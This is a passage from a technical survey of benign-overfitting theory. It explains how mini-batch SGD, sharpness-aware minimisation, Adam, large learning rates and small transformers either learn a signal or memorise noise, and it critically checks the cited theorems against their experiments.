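Frei and colleagues compare their result with a known limit on all methods. For Gaussian noise and random flips, no method that has to learn $\mu$ from the data can guarantee a better error, up to constants in the exponent. A small $Q$ on their data therefore means that the examples contain too little information about $\mu$. In the two-patch data, by contrast, $\mu$ or $-\mu$ appears without noise in one patch of every example. Someone who knew how the data were generated could find $\mu$ up to sign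 by comparing a few examples, then settle the sign by a majority of the labels. Since the examples contain enough information, when the ReLU network fails on these data the cause is the way gradient descent trains it.

Later work removed some of the restrictions on leaky networks. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) starts from the conditions that margin-maximising weights satisfy, and *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) covers less extreme input dimensions. Frei and colleagues left open whether a network with enough weights to fit its data can overfit benignly when there are more examples than input dimensions. The examples cannot all be nearly orthogonal in that case, so neither their argument nor Kou and colleagues' applies.

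## Comparing optimisers: mini-batches, sharpness-aware minimisation and Adam

The ReLU theorem of Kou and colleagues assumes that every step uses the whole training set, which is rare in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues extended the theorem to mini-batches in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (2023). They also proved that sharpness-aware minimisation, a modified form of SGD, generalises on data where ordinary SGD overfits harmfully.

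### Mini-batches

Mini-batch SGD shuffles the $n$ training examples at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), splits them into $n/B$ batches of size $B$, and takes one gradient step per batch. A step still adds only multiples of $\mu$ and of the noise vectors in the batch, so the decomposition stays exact. The inputs of Chen and colleagues may have many patches, one with the signal and all others with the same noise vector. The formulas here are for two patches, which gives the data of Kou and colleagues. The update rules are the full-batch ones for data with flipped labels, except that the sums run over the current batch and $1/B$ replaces $1/n$. For an example in the batch, the noise coefficient changes by

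$$|\Delta\rho_{j,r,i}|=\frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|_2^2}{Bm}\,|\ell_i'|\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r},\xi_i\rangle\big),$$

in the same direction as before. The noise coefficients of all other examples stay where they are.

In full-batch training, each example contributes with weight $1/n$ at every step. In mini-batch training, it contributes with weight $1/B$ once per epoch, which is the same total over the epoch's $n/B$ steps but with different timing. With $n=100$ and $B=10$, for instance, the coefficients of an example in the first batch grow nine steps before those of an example in the last. This matters for the proof because Kou and colleagues kept the loss derivatives within a constant factor of one another by comparing noise coefficients after every step. With mini-batches, that comparison works only at the end of an epoch, when every example has been used equally often. Chen and colleagues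 therefore bound the differences at the end of each epoch, then add the most that any coefficient can change within one epoch, which is small if the learning rate is small.

Between steps that use example $i$, steps on other examples change the filters' responses to its noise vector $\xi_i$ through the cross terms. A filter that responds only weakly to $\xi_i$ could switch off before example $i$ is used again. The proof therefore counts only filters whose initial inner product with $\xi_i$ exceeds $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d/2}$, and shows that these never switch off. At least 13% of the filters of the matching class meet this condition, compared with the 40% that the full-batch proof could use.

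The signal coefficient $\gamma$ needs a separate argument, because a batch can contain mostly flipped labels, which makes $\gamma$ fall. Early in training, the proof relies on having enough batches in which correctly labelled examples of each class make up between a quarter and three quarters of the batch. Once $\gamma$ reaches order $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, the changes within one epoch are too small to alter the sign of $\langle w_{j,r},\mu\rangle$, so each filter responds to the signal patches of one class throughout the epoch. Since an epoch contains every example once, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones as before.

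The threshold does not depend on the batch size. The theorem needs much the same conditions as Kou and colleagues' theorem, except that $d$ must also exceed $Bm/\sigma_p^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The quantity $Q=n\|\mu\|_2^4/(\sigma_p^4d)$ again determines whether the test error is close to $p$ or at least $p+0.1$, so for fixed $n$ and $\sigma_p$ the signal norm $\|\mu\|_2$ still has to grow as $d^{1/4}$.

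### How a perturbation switches filters off

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. At each step it moves a distance $\tau$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\hat\epsilon=\tau\,\frac{\nabla L(W)}{\|\nabla L(W)\|_F},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla L(W+\hat\epsilon).$$

SAM therefore computes two gradients per step. Researchers usually explain its success in terms of the curvature of the loss, but a ReLU network's loss has kinks where the curvature is undefined. Chen and colleagues instead track which filters are active.

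Both gradients are combinations of $\mu$ and the noise vectors, so the update rules keep their form. The main change is that the slope becomes $\sigma'(\langle w_{j,r}+\hat\epsilon_{j,r},\xi_i\rangle)$. Suppose a filter of class $y_i$ responds to $\xi_i$. A stronger response would lower the loss on example $i$, so the filter's perturbation, which points uphill, contains a negative multiple of $\xi_i$. If $\tau$ is large enough, the shifted filter no longer responds to $\xi_i$, its slope is zero, and $\rho_i$ does not grow. If a filter does not respond to $\xi_i$ before the shift, its perturbation has no component along $\xi_i$, so the filter stays inactive, apart from small effects of the cross terms.

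For example, with $m=10$ filters per class, batches of 10, and noise vectors of length 1, each filter initially responds to about half of the batch, and the loss derivatives are about $1/2$ in size. If we ignore the signal's small contribution, the gradient for one filter has length $\frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac12\cdot\sqrt5\approx0.011$, and the gradient for all 20 filters has length 0.05. The perturbation changes an active filter's product with $\xi_i$ by $-\tau\cdot0.005/0.05=-0.1\tau$. With $\tau=2.5$, a product of 0.1 becomes $-0.15$, so the filter is off when SAM computes the second gradient.

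The signal coefficient $\gamma$ keeps growing. If a perturbation stops a filter from responding to $\mu$, the filter responds to $-\mu$ instead. Since positive examples contain $\mu$ and negative ones contain $-\mu$, about half of the batch still contributes to $\gamma$. No other example contains $-\xi_i$, so the noise coefficient gets no similar contribution.

In the proof, SAM runs for about $mB/(12n\eta\|\mu\|_2^2)$ epochs, with $\tau$ of order $m\sqrt B/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$. No positive noise coefficient exceeds $1/12$ in this time, while every signal coefficient reaches a small constant, about 0.02 by the growth rate above. Training then switches to ordinary SGD, which fits the remaining examples, including those with flipped labels. The final test error is at most $p+\epsilon$ as long as $\|\mu\|_2$ exceeds $\sigma_p$ by logarithmic factors, however large $d$ is.

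In the earlier example with $n=100$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma_p=1$ and $\|\mu\|_2=3$, gradient descent gave a signal coefficient of about 0.0009, too small compared with the response of 0.01 to new noise. In the time SAM needs to reach a signal coefficient of 0.02, plain SGD would raise each noise coefficient to about 46 if the loss derivatives stayed at $1/2$. SGD therefore fits all the examples through their noise long before it has learned much signal, and learning then slows because the gradients become small. SAM delays this fit, and its advantage grows with dimension because the response to new noise shrinks as $\sqrt{n/d}$ while SAM's signal coefficient stays at 0.02.

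*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), which reuses the argument, summarises the difference as noise coefficients of order 1 under SAM and order $\log d$ under SGD. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that SAM is better. The proof uses the lower bound of $p+0.1$ on SGD's test error.

The SAM theorem's condition on $\sigma_0$ needs correcting. The theorem sets $\sigma_0$ at about $1/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$, up to logarithms, but it also assumes the conditions of the SGD theorem, which limit $\sigma_0$ to about $\sqrt n/(\sigma_p d)$. Both cannot hold when $d$ exceeds $n^2$. The smaller value seems to be correct, because the key step only requires small initial products, and larger initial weights would respond strongly to new noise.

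### SAM in experiments

Chen and colleagues trained the two-layer network on 20 artificial examples without flipped labels, with 10 filters per class, dimensions from 1,000 to about 20,000 and signal lengths up to 10. With $\tau=0.03$, SAM reached a low test error over a larger range of settings than gradient descent did. This was also true with batches of 10 instead of the full 20. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 helped gradient descent, but its range remained smaller than SAM's.

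These runs support the theorem's conclusion better than its mechanism. They used PyTorch's default initialisation, which gives filters whose products with the noise vectors are typically 0.6 in size. By the estimate used above, a radius of 0.03 lowers an active filter's product by only about 0.07 at $d=1{,}000$ and 0.3 at $d=20{,}000$, so many filters would have stayed active.

They also trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and switched from the ordinary update to SAM at different points. The baseline accuracy was 76.4%. With $\tau=0.02$, SAM gave 77.1% when it started after 10% of training, 76.9% after half and 76.6% after 90%, which is consistent with SAM having its effect early in training. With $\tau=0.01$, accuracy only ranged from 76.9% to 76.7%, and with $\tau=0.05$, SAM did not help.

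In a further test they added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images and trained a wide residual network:

| Variance of added noise | Accuracy with SGD | Accuracy with SAM | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.69% | 97.19% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 95.87% | 96.57% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 93.37% | 13% |
| 1 | 79.50% | 80.37% | 4% |

SAM was better at every noise level, but it removed the smallest share of the errors at the highest level. One might expect that share to grow with the noise if SAM's main benefit were to prevent noise memorisation.

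Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) give more direct counter-evidence in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. One to five epochs of SAM nearly matched a run that used SAM throughout. Using SAM first and SGD afterwards, as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, gave almost no benefit. Their explanation is that SAM quickly leaves the minimum that SGD has found and settles in a flatter one in the same valley of the loss. The signal-noise proof therefore establishes one way SAM can help, but probably not the main one on CIFAR-10.

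### Adam leaves the span

SAM changes the size of the coefficients' updates but keeps the filters within the span of $\mu$ and the noise vectors. Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, does not. For each coordinate it keeps a running average $a$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $b$ of its square:

$$a\leftarrow\beta_1a+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad b\leftarrow\beta_2b+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{a}{\sqrt b}.$$

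If the gradient changes slowly, $a/\sqrt b$ is close to $+1$ or $-1$ in every coordinate. Proofs therefore often start from sign gradient descent, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$, which moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the same amount.

Two coordinates are enough to show the problem. Suppose that $\mu$ is zero in both, and that only example 1 has noise there, with values $(2,1)$. Any combination of $\mu$ and the noise vectors is then a multiple of $(2,1)$ in these coordinates. If a filter of the same class as example 1 responds to its noise, gradient descent moves the filter along $(2,1)$, but a sign step moves it along $(1,1)$. Since

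$$(1,1)=0.6\,(2,1)+0.2\,(-1,2),$$

part of the step is perpendicular to $(2,1)$, and no coefficient in the decomposition can account for it.

One can still track the filter's inner product with the noise. A sign step raises it by $\eta(2+1)=3\eta$, which is $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the noise entries, while a gradient descent step raises it in proportion to the squared length, $2^2+1^2=5$. A sign step therefore favours vectors with many nonzero entries, even small ones. Proofs about Adam use inner products and choose data that make the cross terms easy to control.

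### Full-batch Adam learns the signal and then reverses it

*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses two-patch data with the signal vector $\mu=(1,0,\dots,0)$. The noise vector has Gaussian entries in only $s$ randomly chosen coordinates, with $s$ of order $\sqrt d/n^2$, so different examples almost surely have their noise in different coordinates. Each noise vector also contains $-\alpha y\mu$, a copy of the signal with the wrong sign and a small coefficient $\alpha$. The activation is a power $q\ge3$, and the loss includes the weight decay penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2$.

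Under sign descent, a filter's inner product with the signal rises by at most $\eta$ per step, because $\mu$ has a single nonzero entry. Its product with a noise vector of its class rises by about $\eta s\sigma_p$. With $s=100$ and $\sigma_p=0.1$, $\mu$ and the noise vector both have length about 1, but the product with the noise grows about eight times as fast.

This faster growth eventually turns the signal around. When we ignore weight decay, each example of the filter's own class pushes the first coordinate in proportion to

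$$\sigma'\big(\langle w,y_i\mu\rangle\big)-\alpha\,\sigma'\big(\langle w,\xi_i\rangle\big).$$

At first the signal term is larger, and the filter learns the signal. For $q=3$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the expression becomes negative once the response to the noise is more than $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times the response to the signal. From then on each step lowers the signal product by $\eta$, until the filter points away from the signal of its own class. Weight decay matters only once the network fits the data, and it does not undo the reversal. The training error is zero, but the test error is at least $1/2-o(1)$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $n$ grows.

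Under gradient descent, products with longer vectors grow faster. The signal vector is longer than the noise vectors in this theorem and appears in every example, so the signal product becomes large first, as in the analysis by Cao and colleagues. The noise products stay near their starting size, the wrong-signed copy never gains influence, and the test error tends to zero. The two optimisers start from the same weights and minimise the same loss. If the loss were convex, it would have a single minimum with weight decay, and Zou and colleagues prove that both optimisers would then have nearly the same test error.

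They also trained both on 200 artificial examples with $d=1{,}000$ and the values of $s$, $\sigma_p$, $\alpha$ and $q$ used above:

| | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Test error | 0.884 | 0 |

An error of 0.884 is much worse than guessing, as one would expect if the filters have learned the signal backwards. The measured inner products rose and then reversed, as the proof predicts. About 20 examples share each coordinate in this experiment, so the noise vectors overlap heavily, whereas the theorem would need a dimension of order $n^4$, or 1.6 billion for 200 examples. The reversal therefore does not seem to depend on separate coordinates, but it does depend on the wrong-signed copy, which Zou and colleagues describe as an extreme case.

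Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, found a related weakness in two-layer transformers. Sign gradient descent also fits noisy data quickly there but generalises poorly, and Adam behaves similarly.

### Smaller batches and weight decay

Practitioners run Adam on mini-batches, which changes the result. In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept nearly the same data and network. They proved that Adam's test error is still at least $1/2-o(1)$ if each batch contains a constant fraction of the data, but tends to zero if an epoch has enough batches.

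For SGD, the batch size made no difference to the threshold, because one contribution of weight $1/B$ has the same total weight as $n/B$ contributions of weight $1/n$. In a sign step, the weight of a contribution has no effect once it has determined the sign, so only the number of steps in which it does so matters. With 1,000 examples in batches of 10, the signal is in every batch and can move a filter in all 100 steps of an epoch, but the noise of a given example moves it in only one.

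In the other 99 steps, the coordinates of that noise receive a gradient only from weight decay. This gradient is tiny, but Adam divides it by its own typical size and turns it into a full step towards zero. It can do so once the example's contribution to the running averages has faded, which takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that Adam adds to $b$ to avoid dividing by zero. The theorem therefore requires $n/B$ to be at least of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each epoch then erases the noise memorised in a single step, while the signal keeps growing.

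The same rescaling makes Adam sensitive to the strength $\lambda$ of the weight decay. With initial weights of size $\sigma_0$, the loss gradient is initially of order $\sigma_0^{q-1}$ and the weight-decay gradient is $\lambda\sigma_0$. If $\lambda$ is far above $\sigma_0^{q-2}$, weight decay determines the sign of every step and the weights stay near their initialisation. For $q=3$ and $\sigma_0=0.01$, the threshold $\sigma_0^{q-2}$ is of order 0.01.

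AdamW, a widely used variant, multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step rather than including weight decay in the gradient. Decay is then proportional to the weights and cannot overwhelm a small loss gradient, so $\lambda$ can be much larger. The theorems allow values between about $\min(B^2/n,1)$ and a constant, up to logarithms. AdamW still fails with large batches. To succeed with small ones, it also needs $n/B$ to be well above both $\sqrt n$ and $s\sigma_p$. The second condition means that the signal product can gain much more in one epoch (about $\eta n/B$) than a noise product can (about $\eta s\sigma_p$).

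Tang and colleagues tested these predictions with two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. For both Adam and AdamW, the test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a critical value. At a batch size of 16, Adam's error jumped when the weight decay parameter $\lambda$ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5. The results for weight decay match the theory closely. The learning rate may also explain the effect of batch size, since large batches often need higher rates and the highest they tried was 0.0005. They also note that some modern image networks train well with large batches, despite the theorems.

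Batch size also changes which solution Adam finds in a simpler setting, without a hidden layer, sparse noise or weight decay. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies linear classifiers, for which many directions separate the two classes perfectly. Gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest margin for a given length of the weight vector, and SGD does so at any batch size. Full-batch Adam instead maximises the margin for a given size of the vector's largest entry in absolute value. On one family of structured data, Adam with one example per step provably reaches the same direction as gradient descent.

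### Large steps that help a weak signal

All the proofs so far use small learning rates, under which training approaches a good fit smoothly. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, study steps large enough to overshoot. Each example has three patches. One contains a weak signal $yv$, and in most examples another contains a strong signal $yu$, with $\|u\|_2$ at least ten times $\|v\|_2$. The remaining patches contain noise. Some new examples lack the strong signal, so a network can classify them reliably only if it has learned the weak one.

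The activation is $\max(0,z)^2$ and the loss is $\frac12(f-y)^2$. Write $r=1-yf$ for the amount by which the output on an example falls short of its label. For an active filter of class $y$, a step of SGD on that example multiplies the product with each signal:

$$\langle w,yu\rangle\leftarrow\Big(1+\frac{2\eta\|u\|_2^2}{m}\,r\Big)\langle w,yu\rangle,\qquad \langle w,yv\rangle\leftarrow\Big(1+\frac{2\eta\|v\|_2^2}{m}\,r\Big)\langle w,yv\rangle.$$

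With a small learning rate, $r$ shrinks to zero as soon as the network has learned the strong signal. Suppose $\|u\|_2=2$ and $\|v\|_2=0.4$, so their squared lengths differ by a factor of 25. If the strong product grows a hundredfold before $r$ reaches zero, the weak product grows only by a factor of $100^{1/25}\approx1.2$.

With $m=8$ and $\eta=1.2$, the output on a strong example oscillates. If the weak signal is still negligible and all the active filters have the same product with $yu$, that product alternates between 0.73 and 1.14 (scaled so that 1 gives the correct output), and $yf$ between 0.53 and 1.30. The shortfall $r$ therefore alternates between $+0.47$ and $-0.30$. Each step changes the strong product by an amount proportional to $r$ times the product itself. The product is larger when the output is too high, so a smaller excess undoes the previous rise. The average $r$ is therefore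 positive, and the weak product grows by about 0.8% per cycle, or about a hundredfold in 600 cycles.

The derivative of the squared loss, unlike that of the logistic loss, changes sign at every overshoot, so the coefficient of the strong signal is no longer monotone and goes up and down throughout training. Filters still move only within the span of the signal and noise vectors, but Lu and colleagues have to replace the step-by-step argument with a bound on the sum of $r$ over many steps. If the strong product stays bounded while the output stays away from the label, this sum grows in proportion to time. They argue that the same effect can also let the network learn the signal in the original two-patch data when the SNR is low.

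The theorem assumes the oscillation instead of deriving it. On every example with the strong signal, $|yf-1|$ must stay above a constant $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.8 at every step. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a later review, also states the result with this condition.

In the main simulation, Lu and colleagues used the values of $m$, $\|u\|_2$ and $\|v\|_2$ given above, with 16 training examples, two of them without the strong signal. Over five repetitions with 32 test examples each, test accuracy was 99.38% (one error) at $\eta=1.2$ and 93.75% (ten errors) at $\eta=0.1$. Each test set contained four examples without the strong signal, 20 in all, and guessing on those 20 would give ten errors on average.

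The learning rate of 1.2 is above the theorem's range of $m/(4\|u\|_2^2)$ to $2m/(5\|u\|_2^2)$, which is 0.5 to 0.8 in this simulation. When the strong signal dominates the output, each step multiplies a small deviation from the label by $1-4\eta\|u\|_2^2/m$. The deviation grows only if $\eta$ exceeds $m/(2\|u\|_2^2)$, which is 1.0 here. At 0.8 the factor is $-0.6$ and the oscillation dies out, so it is doubtful whether learning rates in the theorem's range can produce the oscillation the theorem assumes.

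## Transformers: following attention and values together

The networks discussed so far respond to each patch separately and add up the responses, so one patch never affects how the network treats another. A transformer also learns how much weight to give each patch, and that weight depends on the rest of the input. *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a small transformer trained by gradient descent either learns the signal or memorises noise, depending on $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The proof had to follow three weight matrices, and the signal-noise decomposition fits only one of them well.

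### Softmax attention on signal and noise tokens

In a transformer, patches are called tokens. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, each example has $M$ tokens. The first is the signal vector $\mu_+$ if the label is $+1$ and $\mu_-$ if it is $-1$. The two signal vectors are perpendicular and have the same length. The other tokens are Gaussian noise perpendicular to both, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each direction, except that one noise token per example is stronger by a factor of $5\sqrt M$. All labels are correct.

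The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ map each token to a query and a key, which are vectors of length $d_h$. The score $z_{l,a}$ is the inner product of the query of token $l$ with the key of token $a$. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, which are positive and sum to 1 for each query:

$$s_{l,a}=\frac{e^{z_{l,a}}}{\sum_{b=1}^{M}e^{z_{l,b}}}.$$

The value matrix $W_V$ and a fixed output vector $w_O$ turn each token into a single number. We take $w_O$ to have length 1 and write $v=W_Vw_O$, so that the value output of token $a$ is $V_a=\langle v,x_a\rangle$. The network is

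$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{a=1}^{M}s_{l,a}V_a ,$$

an average of the value outputs, weighted by attention. It classifies by the signal if $V_+=\langle v,\mu_+\rangle$ is large and positive, $V_-=\langle v,\mu_-\rangle$ is large and negative, and enough attention falls on the signal token.

### Why one decomposition is not enough

Two derivatives show how the parts depend on one another:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}=\frac1M\sum_{l,a}s_{l,a}\,x_a,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{l,a}}=\frac1M\,s_{l,a}\Big(V_a-\sum_b s_{l,b}V_b\Big).$$

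The first implies that $v$ moves towards a token in proportion to the attention that token receives. The second implies that a positive example raises the score of a token whose value output is above the current weighted average, and lowers the scores of the others. Suppose two tokens have value outputs 0.3 and 0.1 and receive equal attention. Moving a tenth of the total attention to the first token raises the output from 0.20 to 0.22. If both value outputs were 0.1, moving attention would not change the output, so the scores would receive no gradient. The attention scores therefore change only once the value outputs differ, and from then on attention and values reinforce each other.

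The value vector $v$ still has an exact decomposition, because every update adds only multiples of tokens:

$$v^{(t)}=v^{(0)}+\gamma_+^{(t)}\frac{\mu_+}{\|\mu\|_2^2}+\gamma_-^{(t)}\frac{\mu_-}{\|\mu\|_2^2}+\sum_{i,a}\rho_{i,a}^{(t)}\frac{\xi_{i,a}}{\|\xi_{i,a}\|_2^2}.$$

The update rules resemble the earlier ones, with attention in place of the activation's slope:

$$\gamma_+^{(t+1)}=\gamma_+^{(t)}-\frac{\eta\|\mu\|_2^2}{nM}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ell_i'\sum_l s_{l,1}^{(i)},\qquad \rho_{i,a}^{(t+1)}=\rho_{i,a}^{(t)}-\frac{\eta\|\xi_{i,a}\|_2^2}{nM}\,\ell_i'\,y_i\sum_l s_{l,a}^{(i)}.$$

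Attention weights are always positive, so none of these coefficients reverses direction. Jiang and colleagues use the same letters but define both quantities as changes in value outputs. This makes no difference for the signal, because $\mu_+$ is perpendicular to everything else. But their $\rho$ also includes the overlaps with all the other noise tokens, so they are tracking an inner product directly and have to bound the overlaps at every step.

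Queries and keys have no such fixed set of coefficients. The query of $\mu_+$ is a vector $q_+$, and its update is a combination of keys:

$$q_+^{(t+1)}-q_+^{(t)}=\alpha_+^{(t)}k_+^{(t)}+\sum_{i,a}\alpha_{i,a}^{(t)}k_{i,a}^{(t)} .$$

The keys also change by combinations of queries. The coefficients $\alpha$ describe a single step relative to vectors that are changing, so their sum over training would not measure how much of anything was learned. Jiang and colleagues use them to track the scores. The score $\langle q_+,k_+\rangle$ rises by about $\alpha_+\|k_+\|_2^2$ plus a matching term from the key's update, because the random keys of different tokens are nearly perpendicular when $d_h$ is large. The argument therefore requires near-orthogonality both among the noise tokens and among their queries and keys.

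Other proofs avoid this difficulty by merging $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into a single attention vector $u$, with scores $\langle u,x_a\rangle$. The updates of $u$ are then combinations of tokens, so $u$ has an exact decomposition, just as $v$ does. However, this simplified model can't be used to study how queries and keys interact.

### How attention comes to rest on the signal

Suppose that $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large. Jiang and colleagues divide training into three stages.

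**The values separate.** The value outputs start at random, with size at most about $d_h^{-1/4}$, and a noise token's output may start larger than the signal's. Attention is nearly uniform and hardly changes, because the value outputs differ very little. $V_+$ grows steadily, since about half the examples contain $\mu_+$. After about $1/(\eta d_h^{1/4}\|\mu\|_2^2)$ steps, $V_+$ is at least $3M$ times as large as any noise output in the positive examples, and $-V_-$ is similarly larger in the negative ones. From this point the scores can only move in favour of the signal.

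**Attention concentrates.** The network's output is still small, so the loss derivatives stay near $-1/2$ and $V_+$ grows in proportion to time. Let $\Lambda$ be the lead of the signal's score over that of a noise token. The lead grows in proportion to $V_+$ and to the attention that has not yet reached the signal, which is about $e^{-\Lambda}$ once the lead is large. Measuring time from the start of this stage, this gives

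$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}\approx c\,t\,e^{-\Lambda},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{\Lambda}\approx e^{\Lambda_0}+\frac{c\,t^2}{2}.$$

The score therefore grows only logarithmically, but the attention left on noise shrinks as $1/t^2$. In the proof, $e^\Lambda$ for the signal token's own query reaches about $\sqrt{d_h}/n$, up to logarithmic factors, by the end of this stage. This is one reason the theorem needs very high-dimensional queries and keys.

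**The loss converges.** On the training examples, nearly all attention is now on the signal token, so the output on a positive example is close to $V_+$. The loss derivative falls roughly as $e^{-V_+}$, and $V_+$ grows logarithmically in time until it reaches about $\log(1/\epsilon)$. These direct estimates replace the reference network of the two-stage method.

The proof does not show that attention is equally concentrated on a new example. The query of an unseen noise token has a random score with the signal's key, so the token may attend elsewhere. But the value vector responds strongly to the signal and weakly to new noise, which is enough for a confident, correct output.

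Research on other small transformers supports this order. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained one to decide whether a word of any length contains a particular symbol. They proved that the transformer cannot learn the task for every symbol if training starts from uniform attention, takes one step on the attention weights, and then fully trains the output weights. It does learn the task when training takes one step on the output weights first, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights further. Li and colleagues found that, under sign gradient descent, the value response to noise shifted within two steps, while the query and key products had barely changed.

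### The threshold and where it lies

The theorem has two sides:

| | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ below a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Training attention rests on | the signal token | the strong noise token |
| Steps needed, up to constants | $1/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|_2^2)$ | $n/(\eta\epsilon\sigma_p^2d)$ |
| Training loss | at most $\epsilon$ | at most $\epsilon$ |
| Test loss | tends to zero | $\Theta(1)$ |

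As in the smooth convolutional case, the second column concerns the loss and does not prove that predictions are wrong.

Jiang and colleagues point out that for SNR below 1, the requirement on $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is weaker than the one on $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ in Cao and colleagues, and they attribute the improvement to the transformer. With uniform attention and loss derivatives of $-1/2$, $V_+$ grows by $\eta\|\mu\|_2^2/(4M)$ per step and the response to an ordinary noise token grows by $\eta\sigma_p^2d/(2nM)$. The ratio is therefore already $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$ while attention is still uniform, so the exponent 2 comes from the linear value path, whose growth does not depend on starting values. If attention stayed uniform, the signal and noise responses would keep growing in a fixed proportion, much as in the ReLU network. Softmax makes them compete by giving more attention to whichever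 response is larger, which slows the growth of the other.

The same calculation predicts where the boundary lies. The strong noise token grows $25M$ times as fast as an ordinary one, so the signal matches it only at $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=50M$, which is 800 for $M=16$. Jiang and colleagues simulated the model with that $M$, $d=1{,}024$, between 2 and 20 examples and an SNR from 0.16 to 15.6. The curve $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=1{,}000$ almost followed the observed boundary between test losses above and below 0.2. The constant is large because their SNR compares the signal with the ordinary noise tokens, but the signal has to match the strong one.

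They also tracked two single runs with four tokens, in which the strong noise was 20 times the ordinary noise and the predicted boundary is again 800. Attention moved to the signal in the run with $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\approx1{,}950$ and to the strong noise token in the run with $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\approx440$.

The proof covers much more extreme settings than the simulation. The formula for the length of the first stage makes sense only if $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds $1{,}500M^3$, which is about six million for $M=16$. With 20 examples, an SNR of 1 and the target loss of 0.01, the theorem would also require $d_h$ to be about four million and $d$ about $1.6\times10^{13}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the simulation used 512 and 1,024 respectively.

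Jiang and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after adding noise around the edges of the images. Test loss fell with more training examples and with a stronger image relative to the noise. Most learning methods would show the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence about the exponent. Jiang and colleagues name as the main limitation of their proof its reliance on a strong noise token, which ensures that attention settles on one token when the network memorises.

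### Wrong labels

Magen, Shang and colleagues (*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, 2024) object that a result that covers only correctly labelled data hardly tests whether fitting the data conflicts with generalising. They flip a small fraction $p$ of the labels and use the merged model, which has one attention vector $u$ and one value vector $v$, both starting at zero.

The first step of gradient descent changes only $v$, because the gradient for $u$ is zero when all value outputs are zero. The second step changes both. In a mislabelled example, the signal token now has a value output of the wrong sign and the noise tokens have the right one, so moving attention to the noise lowers the loss. After these two steps, the network's predictions match every training label, including the wrong ones, and its test error is close to $p$. With two tokens and the weakest signal the theorem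 allows, at least 97% of the attention in mislabelled examples is on noise. In correctly labelled examples, at least half of the attention stays on the signal if the signal strength, measured by $\sqrt n\,\mathrm{SNR}$, stays bounded.

The theorem requires an SNR of at least order $1/\sqrt n$, which is again a condition on $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, and a step size within a window 2% wide. Magen and colleagues also studied the solution with the largest margin for a given size of the weights. For that solution the SNR condition is tight, and a smaller SNR leads to harmful overfitting. However, *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) describes benign overfitting with $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ far below $1/n$ in a related model, so the boundary is not universal. That paper follows the gap between the attention scores of tokens, and its conference version reports that generalisation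 appears only after an initial phase of overfitting.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, return to separate queries and keys. They use two tokens, flip labels with a probability $\alpha$ below one half, and let the noise overlap with the signal. They describe the output layer as learnable, although the training rules they list update only the queries, keys and values. Their main addition is a bound for each stage of training. When $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large, the bound on the test error in the last stage, which begins at step $T_2$, is

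$$\alpha+\exp\!\Big(c-c'\,\frac{\eta^4(t-T_2)^4\|\mu\|_2^6\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Big)$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$. When $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, the test loss ends above 0.48 for $\alpha=0$ and above 0.72 as $\alpha$ approaches one half. The first of these limits is again compatible with mostly correct predictions.

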